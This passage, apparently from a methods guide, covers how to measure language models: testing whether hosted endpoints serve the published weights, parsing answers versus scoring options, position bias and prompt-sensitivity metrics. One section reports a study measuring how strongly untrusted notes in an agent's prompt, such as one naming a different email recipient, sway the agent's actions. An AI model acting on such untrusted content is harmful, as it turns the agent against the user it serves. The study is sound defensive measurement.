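2. Collect about ten responses to each prompt from a reference and ten from the service, with the same settings. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy run from the published weights. For a closed model, it can only be the same service at an earlier time.
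3. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token. This is their similarity, $k$.
4. Average the similarity within the reference sample ($\bar{k}_{RR}$), within the service sample ($\bar{k}_{SS}$) and between the two ($\bar{k}_{RS}$), and compute

$$D = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{SS} - 2\,\bar{k}_{RS}$$

5. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "service" among the responses to each prompt many times and recompute $D$ each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a $D$ at least as large as the real one.

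If both samples come from the same model, responses are about as similar between the samples as within them, and $D$ is close to 0. If responses match at 20 positions on average within each sample but at only 17 between them, $D$ is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. The shuffles then test whether a $D$ this large could arise by chance.

In simulations with 250 responses from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

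Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave responses that differed from those of the published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

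A hosted model can fail the test without being worse. On coding problems, the distance between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy. Passing is also weak evidence that the model is unchanged. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied the test to quantized versions of smaller models and found that its power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. The study also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different inference software. It treats these as false results, which is correct when testing whether the host swapped the model, but they are real differences for a researcher who wants comparable answers before and after a software update.

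A trusted local copy of the model allows other tests. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that takes one response per prompt from the service and about 100 from the local model, then checks how the service's tokens rank in the local model's probabilities. If both are the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread. *DiFR*'s own method compares the service's tokens with those of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed.

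### Cheaper ways to monitor a service

Log-probabilities make monitoring much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token and save the log-probabilities of the leading candidate tokens. These values vary between calls, so the method averages each token's log-probability over several calls in each of two periods, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. A shuffling test like the one above then gives a p-value.

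In tests on deliberately altered open-weight models, this method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. However, the method requires log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned them, and the newest closed models generally don't.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues get similar sensitivity from text alone by looking for prompts on which two candidates for the first token are nearly tied. They send very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. These prompts are sensitive because the log-odds between two tokens equal their logit gap divided by the temperature, so a low temperature magnifies small changes in the gap. Suppose a small update moves the gap between tokens B and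 C from 0 to 0.02. At temperature 1, the share of B (counting only B and C) rises from 50% to 50.5%, which would be hard to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 88%.

They found such prompts on more than 70% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method suits hosted open-weight models, but researchers must be able to set a low temperature and see the first token the model generates. They can do neither with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they have to compare repeated visible answers instead.

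### Running control prompts

A fixed set of control prompts, which the researcher sends before, during and after the study, works with any kind of access.

1. **Choose about 25 prompts** in the same format as the study's own. Include questions with different correct answers and several on which the model wavers, since small changes show up there first. If the study measures confidence or bias, include prompts that ask for a confidence level or contain counterfactual pairs.
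2. **Before the study**, run each prompt ten times, and do the same again the next day. The difference between the two days shows how much the service normally varies.
3. **During the study**, mix full rounds of control prompts in with the study's prompts, with identical settings. If you send them separately at a quiet hour, they may run in smaller batches than the study's prompts.
4. **After the study**, run the full set once more.
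5. **Compare each round with the first**, using the model equality test on the text. Check accuracy, refusals, response length and stated confidence as well. Ten checks at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm, so a 0.5% level is safer.
6. **If a check fails**, repeat it at once. If it fails again, go back to the last clean round and rerun everything after it, or report the two periods separately.

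A round of 250 responses with 500 output tokens each costs about $2.50 at Opus 5.5's price. It will detect a swapped model more reliably than a subtle update, because a five-point fall in accuracy over 250 answers could easily be chance. The hourly one-token check is worth adding where log-probabilities are available.

The researcher should also keep a record of each run. Michaelov and colleagues advise reporting versions, dates, software and hardware (see the table).

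| | Closed model | Open-weight model from a host | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | Name requested, name returned, retirement date | Host, model name, stated precision | Source, exact revision, download date, precision, a stored copy of the weights |
| **Input** | Every message sent, any system prompt the provider publishes | Every message sent, the chat template if the host discloses it | The full text after the chat template, tokenizer version |
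| **Settings** | Reasoning effort, token limit, tools, any sampling settings the service accepts | The same, plus a test that the host obeys them | Temperature, top-p, top-k, seed, token limit |
| **Serving** | API or app, any intermediary, speed tier, fallback on or off | The host's answers about hardware and software | Inference software and version, GPU type and number, batch size |
| **Each response** | Time, raw text, refusal label, answering model | Time, raw text, log-probabilities if offered | Time, raw text, log-probabilities |

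Some services also return an identifier for the system behind the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2024 documentation for a field called "system_fingerprint", which helps users track changes to that system. Researchers should save the identifier where it exists, but they still need the control prompts even when it stays the same, because the provider decides which changes it reflects.

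## Turning responses into answers and probabilities

Suppose a model replies to the Python question with "Sure! Joining the strings gives aab, so the answer is (B)." A person reads this as B, but a program needs a rule to extract the answer, and researchers use three such rules.

| Method | What the researcher does | What it needs | Result for this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option scoring | Compares the log-probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of the reply | Log-probabilities for the options | The highest-scoring letter, though the model was about to write "Sure" |
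| First token | Takes the first token the model generates | Text | "Sure", which is not an option |
| Parsing | Extracts the answer from the full reply | Text | B |

Researchers can only parse answers from the text that the newest closed models generate, while many open-weight studies still use option scoring. If a comparison uses a different method for each kind of model, an effect of the method can look like a difference between the models.

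### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often option scoring picks a different answer from the one the model goes on to write. They gave six open-weight chat models questions from MMLU and from OpinionQA, a set of opinion-poll questions, and showed each question ten times with the options shuffled. For five of the models, the MMLU results were as follows, although the prompt told the models to give only a single letter:

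| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from option scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Comparing accuracy scores misses much of the disagreement between the two methods. Mixtral's two scores are almost equal, but the methods gave different answers to one question in eleven. All of that disagreement would affect a study of prompt sensitivity, because such a study compares answers question by question.

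Refusals explain part of the gap. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, but option scoring still returns a letter for each one. This problem especially affects studies of social bias because they often ask about sensitive topics.

An example in the prompt can also distort the scores. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", option scoring chose C about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly. In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less when the options were reordered. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports the same advantage for written answers, except in a model whose first tokens already matched its text.

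These models are old, and newer ones follow formats better, but a newer model's first token can still be a poor indicator of its answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on maths problems. When the study forced the model to begin with less likely tokens, the model solved nearly as many problems, so the 0.995 measured how fixed its opening was and had little to do with whether the answer would be right.

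### Scoring options the model would not write

Option scoring usually ends by dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options. The results add up to 1 even if the model had almost no chance of writing any of the options.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers, given only a short note about the source text, would answer it correctly. The model had to reply with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B began by answering the quoted question instead, giving the letter A a probability of almost 1. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion, but dividing each number's probability by that total still produced an ordinary-looking forecast.

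Guo and colleagues tested such forecasts with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49, about the same as the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number would naturally come next, the average rose to 0.62. The forecasts were still poor, with a mean squared error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from forecasting 50% every time.

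A low total probability for the options is a warning sign, but the scores may still be useful. Guo and colleagues also tested a confidence measure in the software library lm-polygraph, which shows a model its own answer and reads the probability of the word "True". On MMLU the measure did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50, because the models were about to write an answer letter. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised the AUC to 0.66, even though the two words together had a median probability of about one in ten billion or less.

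Researchers who use option scores should therefore check several things on a sample of their own prompts:

- **The total probability of the options.** Guo and colleagues use a median below 0.5 as their warning level.
- **The most probable token and the text that follows it.** These show whether the model is answering the intended question.
- **The options' first tokens.** In Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token, so the first token could not distinguish them.
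- **The last characters of the prompt.** Mistral's chat template left out a space, and the model's most likely next token was often that space.
- **Whether the scores predict what they should.** If starting the reply for the model fixes the total, this still needs testing.

These checks need log-probabilities for tokens the researcher chooses. A service that lists only the most likely tokens allows a partial version of the checks. *MORABLES* (2025) found that the answer letters were consistently among the 20 tokens that OpenAI's interface listed for GPT-4o.

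### Parsing the full text

Most parsers look for a pattern such as "answer is (B)". How often they fail depends on the model and the test. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed on 0.1% of MMLU replies from Gemma 3 27B, 21.8% of those from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 94.1% of those from the smallest EuroLLM model. Wang and colleagues found that string matching classified only 55% of replies to their opinion questions correctly. A small model they trained on about 1,000 labelled replies classified 99% correctly.

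The treatment of unparsed replies also changes the result. Suppose a parser reads 90 of 100 replies to four-option questions, and 80 of those are correct. Accuracy is 80% if the other ten count as wrong, 89% if they are left out, and about 82.5% if the program guesses their answers at random. If one wording produces more unparsed replies than another, the scoring rule can create apparent prompt sensitivity.

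Guessing is the worst option because it adds noise and hides the failure. *ABCD* (2026) describes the fallback in the scoring program for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. If the usual patterns fail, the program takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. The word "I" fits that pattern, so a refusal such as "I cannot help with that" would count as choosing option I.

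*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses a better procedure. It tries fixed patterns first and sends only the replies they can't parse to a second language model, to check whether they indicate the correct letter. It excludes replies that remain unclear and records which method scored each of the others. These exclusions can still bias the result, since models refuse some topics more than others. It is safer to keep refusals and unclear replies as separate categories and report how often each occurs for each wording and each group.

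A second model also makes mistakes, so someone should check a sample by hand. The benchmark makes this easier by requiring its judges to justify their decisions in writing. Reading these justifications showed that the judges had marked valid synonyms wrong when some answer keys omitted them.

### Asking for a judgement and comparing probabilities

Even with a perfect parser, asking a model about a sentence measures something different from the probability it gives that sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate this with "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The question tests both whether the model has learned the grammar and whether it can report what it has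 learned.

Hu and Levy ran both kinds of test on three Flan-T5 models and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words, judge a single sentence, and choose the better of two sentences. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave results as good as or better than asking the model. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. A wrong answer to a question about grammar therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

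Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Comparing probabilities worked better for models below 70 billion parameters, but asking the model worked better for the larger ones. Hu and Levy's finding that asking underestimates a model may therefore not apply to today's large models.

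Song and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that asking a model a question and reading its probabilities directly measure different things. Both methods were accurate, but agreement between them was only about 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models also showed no special knowledge of their own probabilities, since a model's answers predicted them no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model trained from a different random start. Asking a closed model how likely it was to give another answer is therefore a poor substitute for the missing log-probability.

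Probabilities are also an imperfect measure of grammaticality, because a sentence can be grammatical but unlikely. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) questions whether comparing probabilities measures grammar or only how common the text is. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model's internal states may represent grammaticality separately from probability.

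Researchers should choose a method that fits the claim they want to test. To find out whether a model tends to write "she" after "The nurse said that", a researcher should measure the probability of "she". To find out what the model tells users who ask whether nurses are usually women, the researcher should ask the model that question, since neither result can substitute for the other.

### What sampling costs

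With text alone, the researcher has to count answers over repeated runs. If an answer has probability $p$, the standard error of its share in $n$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and 20 samples, the standard error is about 0.07, so 20 samples can't reliably tell apart a model that gives an answer 90% of the time and one that gives it 80% of the time.

Rare answers are harder to measure. The chance that an answer with probability 0.001 appears at least once in $n$ samples is $1 - 0.999^n$, which reaches 95% only at about 3,000 samples.

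Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. Estimates from counts are too low on average, by roughly $(K-1)/(2n)$ nats for $K$ possible answers and $n$ samples (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). A single sample always gives an entropy of zero, however uncertain the model is. The bias shrinks with more samples, but a model sampled 20 times will still look more certain, on average, than the same model sampled 100 times. Researchers should therefore compare entropies only at equal sample sizes or correct for the difference. The formula is unreliable for free-text answers, where $K$ is large and unknown.

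| Samples | Standard error at p = 0.9 | Chance of seeing an answer with p = 0.001 | Entropy shortfall with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.067 | 2% | 0.075 nats |
| 100 | 0.030 | 10% | 0.015 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 63% | 0.0015 nats |
| 3,000 | 0.005 | 95% | 0.0005 nats |

Log-probabilities avoid these problems when the model answers immediately. Suppose one call returns −0.22 for B and −1.61 for C, which correspond to probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. The log-odds are −0.22 − (−1.61) = 1.39. Estimating the log-odds from counts with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 2,500 runs. If C never appeared in those runs, the counts would give no finite estimate.

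### Why reasoning narrows the gap

This advantage mostly disappears when a model reasons before it answers, because the answer's overall probability is a sum over all possible reasoning traces and one call samples only one of them. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to B in 60% of traces, after which it writes B with probability 0.99, and to C in the other 40%, after which it writes B with probability 0.01. The overall probability of B is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, and the log-odds of B versus C are 0.4. A single call with log-probabilities would instead give log-odds of either 4.6 or −4.6, depending on which trace the model sampled.

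*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports this effect in models that answer questions about images. On 200 maths problems, the model reasoned and answered, then did both again with its earlier work still in view. By the second round, the log-probability of the answer had risen almost to zero, which would suggest near-certainty. The paper concludes that a reasoning trace that builds strongly towards one answer has a weaker form of the same effect within a single reply.

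Publishing the weights doesn't solve this, because nobody can list every possible trace. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) studied 16 open-weight models and still had to estimate answer probabilities by sampling. They stopped each trace every 16 tokens, had the model finish it 16 times from there and counted the answers, keeping unreadable ones as a separate category. A 600-token trace would need more than 600 continuations, and an estimate near 0.5 would still have a standard error of 0.125 at each stopping point.

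A researcher with access to log-probabilities can record the answer's probability after each sampled trace and average these values instead of counting final answers. The expected precision is never lower than with counting, but the gain is small when each trace nearly determines the answer. In the example above, 100 traces give a standard error of 0.048 with averaging and 0.049 with counting.

Researchers can turn reasoning off on many open-weight models. This makes the single-call probability meaningful again, but the result applies only to the model without reasoning, and users may get quite different answers when reasoning is on.

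### Preferences for positions and labels

Response bias can change a multiple-choice score by many points. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models for this bias. A 30-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 53.1% on MMLU with the answer options in their original order. Its score rose to 68.2% when the correct answer was always moved to A and fell to 41.2% when it was always moved to D.

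To separate the effect of the answer letters from that of their positions, they shuffled the letters in some prompts and removed them in others. They then measured how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied with the letter or position of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. The letters were therefore the main cause of the variation in that model, although some other models still favoured certain positions after the letters were removed.

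*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 candidates and found that most models favoured those early in the list, more strongly as the list grew. Numbering the candidates in reverse made little difference, so the preference was for early positions rather than low numbers.

**Permuting the options** works with any kind of model access. The researcher asks the question with the options in several orders and maps each letter back to the option it stood for. The researcher then averages the probabilities if log-probabilities are available, and otherwise counts votes. With four options, four rotations put every option at every letter once, while all possible orders would take 24 calls. Zheng and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities flattens the distribution, so a calibration study shouldn't compare averaged scores with scores from a single order.

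Balancing the order of the options cancels position bias in the totals, but individual answers stay biased. *CCD-Bench* (2025) asked 17 models to choose among ten responses to a dilemma. Each response represented a different cultural region and appeared about equally often in each of the ten positions. The models chose the Eastern European response 15.5% of the time when it came first and 6.4% when it came eighth.

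**Correcting with token probabilities** takes less computation. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to the model's preference for that letter times its preference for the option's content. With two options, the two preferences add in log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of A against B are 1.5 when A is "aab" and B is "ab", and −0.3 after they swap places. Half the sum of these log-odds, 0.6, is the preference for the letter A, and half the difference, 0.9, is the preference for "aab".

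With more options, PriDe averages the log-probability of each letter $d_i$ over the $m$ rotations of the question, $x_1$ to $x_m$, and turns the averages into probabilities:

$$\bar{\ell}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P(d_i \mid x_k), \qquad P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) = \frac{e^{\bar{\ell}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\bar{\ell}_j}}$$

Rotating the options puts each one under every letter once, so its content adds the same amount to each letter's average and cancels out, leaving the model's preference for particular letters. PriDe estimates this preference on a small share of the questions. For the rest, it divides the observed probabilities by the average preference and rescales them to add up to 1. For 1,000 four-option questions, rotating the options in every question takes 4,000 calls, while rotating them in 5% of the questions and correcting the rest takes 1,150.

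The method relies on a model's letter preference being similar from one question to the next. Zheng and colleagues found that it usually was, though accuracy could fall slightly when they estimated the preference on one subject and applied the estimate to a very different one.

For closed models whose APIs return only text, permutation is more practical than PriDe. Zheng and colleagues did apply PriDe to GPT-3.5 Turbo by sampling 100 answers in place of each set of probabilities, but at that rate the 1,150 calls become 115,000. *GYROval* (2026) slightly overstates the case by calling permutation the only workable remedy.

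Newer models have less of this bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters in five languages. Large recent models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 were much less affected than small ones, and models that reason at length were almost unaffected. Zheng and colleagues had found that telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step helped little, so the improvement probably depends on more than a prompt that asks for reasoning.

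Researchers should still permute the options. The 2026 tests used questions with correct answers, which give a model a reason to choose one option. When two job applicants are equally qualified, even a weak preference for the first one listed could decide the choice. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) offers a measure for such cases that compares a model's answers across orders and needs no correct answer.

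### A yes/no substitute for closed models

Some older closed models return log-probabilities for the most likely candidates for each token. These can be enough to score "yes" against "no", but not to score a long answer the researcher has chosen. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the yes/no comparison as a substitute for scoring full answers in a study of AI agents that act on information from several sources. For example, an agent might have to email Alice while an untrusted note in its prompt names someone else.

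On open-weight models, Liao and colleagues measured the log-odds of a fixed action, such as sending to Alice's address, with different pieces of information present. No closed model they tried allowed this. They therefore showed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini a proposed action and asked whether the information supported it. The score was

$$\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

for the first token of the reply. They computed it with all the information present and again without the untrusted competing items, and took the absolute difference. A constant preference for saying "yes" cancels out in this subtraction.

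The experiment used 120 cases in three wordings. Untrusted information had strongly influenced the open-weight models in half of the cases and had little influence in the rest. On the two most reliable wordings, the average shift for GPT-4o mini was 3.69 in the high-influence cases and 2.98 in the low-influence ones. For GPT-4o, the averages were 1.41 and 1.45, so the measure didn't separate the two groups.

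The GPT-4o result is hard to interpret because the yes/no substitute may have failed, or GPT-4o may be sensitive to different cases from the open-weight models that Liao and colleagues used to choose the test cases. On two open-weight models where they could run both methods, yes/no results correlated with direct scores at about 0.73 to 0.76. That supports using the substitute to look for broad patterns, but not to replace individual scores. The substitute also measures the model's judgement of an action rather than how likely the model is to take it, the same difference that Hu and Levy found for grammar.

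Liao and colleagues had to leave out five of the 360 results for GPT-4o mini because "yes" or "no" was missing from the list of leading tokens. All five came from the third wording. A token is missing only when its probability is very low, so dropping such cases removes some of the most extreme scores. If "yes" has a log-probability of −0.01 and the list ends at −9 without "no", the log-odds are at least 8.99. It is better to record this limit and check whether the conclusion changes when the true value lies beyond it.

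The other closed services that Liao and colleagues tried either rejected requests for log-probabilities or returned no usable ones. With these services, researchers can only count "yes" and "no" answers over repeated runs, which misses large changes in log-odds near certainty. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-odds fall by 2.3, but the expected number of "no" answers in 100 runs rises only from 0.1 to 1.

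## Measuring sensitivity to the prompt

Measuring prompt sensitivity takes five steps:

1. **Decide what may vary.** It can be the formatting (colons, capital letters, line breaks), the instruction around the question, or the wording of the question itself. A model may be stable under one kind of change and not another.
2. **Write the prompts**, or have a language model generate them.
3. **Check that they mean the same.** If they don't, a different answer may be the right response.
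4. **Run every prompt on the same questions**, in random order and more than once.
5. **Report the distribution of scores** and the number of prompts, not only the average or the best score.

Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, suggest reading the median of such a distribution as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get.

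The third step is easy to get wrong. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two OpenAI models rewrite the prompts of two benchmarks, then refined the rewrites by hand. The rewrites scored 0.93 to 0.95 out of 1 on an automatic similarity measure, but human annotators judged that only 88% to 92% of a sample had kept their meaning. Roughly one rewrite in ten could therefore have changed the answer because the prompt's meaning had changed.

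### Searching formats and estimating the distribution

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by changing only the format. Their tool, FormatSpread, takes a template with fields such as "Passage:" and "Answer:" and generates versions with different separators, spacing, capitalization and option labels. It then estimates the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

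Testing hundreds of formats on every question would be expensive, so FormatSpread concentrates on the formats likely to score highest or lowest. It keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy, draws one value from each distribution, and tests the format with the highest draw on another small batch of questions. It then updates that format's distribution with the results and repeats. Half the tests are used to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 320 formats and 2,500 questions, testing 5% of the combinations gave a spread within two points of the true one. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, and running it on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task.

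The results are now mainly of historical interest. Across 53 classification tasks, ten random prompt formats gave a median spread in accuracy of 7.5 percentage points. One task was to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype, where random guessing would have scored 25%. Removing two colons from the template raised accuracy on that task from 4% to 83%.

One weakness of the spread is that it grows with the number of prompts. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected spread is about 10 points with 12 prompts and 15 points with 100. Spreads from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of prompts.

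PromptEval, the method of Polo and colleagues, estimates the whole distribution. It treats the study as a grid with a row for each prompt template and a column for each question, and fills in only a few cells. To predict the rest, it fits a model from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ measures how well template $i$ works and $\beta_j$ measures how hard question $j$ is. Suppose one template has $\theta = 1$ and another has $\theta = 0.5$. On a question with $\beta = 0$, the predicted chances of a correct answer are 73% and 62%. On an easy question with $\beta = -2$, they are 95% and 92%. Each template's score is the average of the observed and predicted cells in its row. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text to predict $\theta_i$.

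On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the distribution of accuracy across 100 prompt templates with only as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full, or 2% of the total. The method requires only whether each answer was right or wrong, so it works on closed models. It can estimate the median from few evaluations but needs more for the extremes.

The statistical model assumes that a good template raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question, which is doubtful across subjects. When Polo and colleagues ran 15 open-weight language models on the full grid, most had an average spread of about 10 points within a subject, but the spread in the overall MMLU score was small. Templates that did well in one subject often did badly in another, so the effects partly cancelled out. It is therefore safer to fit the statistical model within one subject, as they did.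 A stable overall score is also weak evidence that a language model is stable on any one topic.

### Scores, answers and correctness

Scores can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings, with these results:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right under both wordings | 60 |
| Right only under the first | 10 |
| Right only under the second | 10 |
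| Wrong under both, with the same answer | 12 |
| Wrong under both, with different answers | 8 |

The model scores 70% under each prompt, so the spread is zero, but answer consistency, the share of questions that get the same answer under every prompt, is only 72%.

Zhuo and colleagues' PromptSensiScore looks at whether correctness changes. For each question, it takes every pair of prompts and counts the share of pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. If $k$ of $n$ prompts give a correct answer, that share is

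$$S = \frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The PromptSensiScore is the average of $S$ over all questions, which is 0.20 in the example above. With 12 prompts, a question that the model answers correctly with 11 of them has $S = 11/66$, or about 0.17. Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model robust if its score is below 0.1.

The score depends partly on accuracy. With 12 prompts, a model that is right 95% of the time cannot score above about 0.10, while a model that is right 55% of the time could reach 0.54. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which examined 132,000 prompt variants, reports that prompts with better results also give less variable output. This may be partly the same effect, since results near the maximum have little room to vary.

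Answer consistency is the best of these measures for most purposes. It doesn't require an answer key, so it also works for questions about opinions or job applicants. It also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. Score spread is more useful for deciding how far to trust a published benchmark result.

### Separating prompt effects from sampling noise

All of these measures also pick up random variation between runs. Suppose a researcher runs 12 prompts once each on the same 100 questions, and the 12 accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The researcher then runs one of the prompts many times and finds a standard deviation of 4 points. That is the amount to expect if the model gets each question right in 80% of runs. The two kinds of variation are independent, so their variances add up:

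$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = \sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}$$

$$\sigma_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{25 - 16} = 3$$

The prompts account for a standard deviation of 3 points rather than 5. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the study has found no measurable prompt effect.

The 3-point estimate is itself uncertain. If the prompts had no effect, 12 single runs would still show a standard deviation of 5 points or more about one time in ten. Running each prompt four times and averaging the scores cuts the rerun variance from 16 to 4. The same prompt effect would then give an observed standard deviation of about 3.6 points, while noise alone would give 2 points and almost never reach 3.6. The repeated runs also provide the estimate of the noise.

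The correction matters most for models whose temperature the researcher can't set. With greedy decoding on an open-weight model, reruns differ only through small numerical effects, so the correction is small. The newest closed models always sample their answers. If an open-weight model and a closed model both have a true prompt effect of 3 points, a researcher who skips the correction could measure 3 points for the first and 5 for the second, and wrongly conclude that the closed model is more sensitive.

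PromptSensiScore needs a similar check. If a model answers each question correctly in 90% of runs, whatever the prompt, two runs on the same question will differ in correctness 18% of the time, so its PromptSensiScore would be 0.18 even though the prompt has no effect. Researchers can calculate the same score from reruns of a single prompt and see how much higher the score is when the prompts vary.

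A result from Zhuo and colleagues shows why this baseline is needed. GPT-4 rated models' answers to Arena Hard Auto, a set of difficult open-ended requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording a request changed the rating of a model's answer by about 0.25 on average, nearly as much as switching from Llama 3 8B to the much larger Llama 3 70B (0.275). Either the models were extremely sensitive to wording or the ratings of single answers were very noisy. Rerunning the same wording would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

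Greedy decoding and sampling aren't fully comparable even after noise correction, because greedy decoding turns small changes in probability into different answers when two options are nearly tied. Zhuo and colleagues found in three open-weight models that the questions most sensitive to the prompt were also the ones the model was least confident about. A researcher comparing an open-weight model with a closed one should also run the open-weight model with sampling.

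### Measures that need probabilities or weights

Measures based on probabilities or internal states can detect changes that don't alter the answer.

| Measure | What it compares between prompts | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score spread, answer consistency, PromptSensiScore | Scores or answers | Text |
| POSIX | The likelihood of a given response | Log-probabilities for text the researcher chooses |
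| Gradient bound | Internal states, and how strongly the answer depends on them | Weights |
| Interaction measure | The effects of combinations of words | Weights |

**POSIX**, an index that Chatterjee and colleagues proposed in 2024, measures how much the likelihood of a given response changes when the prompt is replaced with another that has the same meaning. Suppose "aab" has a log-probability of −0.1 under one wording and −0.9 under another. The model may write "aab" both times, so its answers look consistent even though the log-probability has fallen by 0.8. This approach also suits free-text answers, where two responses rarely match word for word. The newest closed models don't return the probabilities needed to calculate the index.

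**The gradient bound** comes from Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be a model's internal states at some layer for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $y$ be the correct answer. If the states are close, the change in the answer's log-probability is approximately the gradient (how steeply the log-probability changes as the state moves) multiplied by the difference between the states. It follows that

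$$|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

Liu and Chu calculated the right-hand side for 11 open-weight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The states for inputs with the same meaning moved apart, although Liu and Chu had expected a network to bring them together, as image classifiers do with pictures of the same kind of object. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the states grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. In most of their tests, typing errors moved the states furthest, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, and then by paraphrases.

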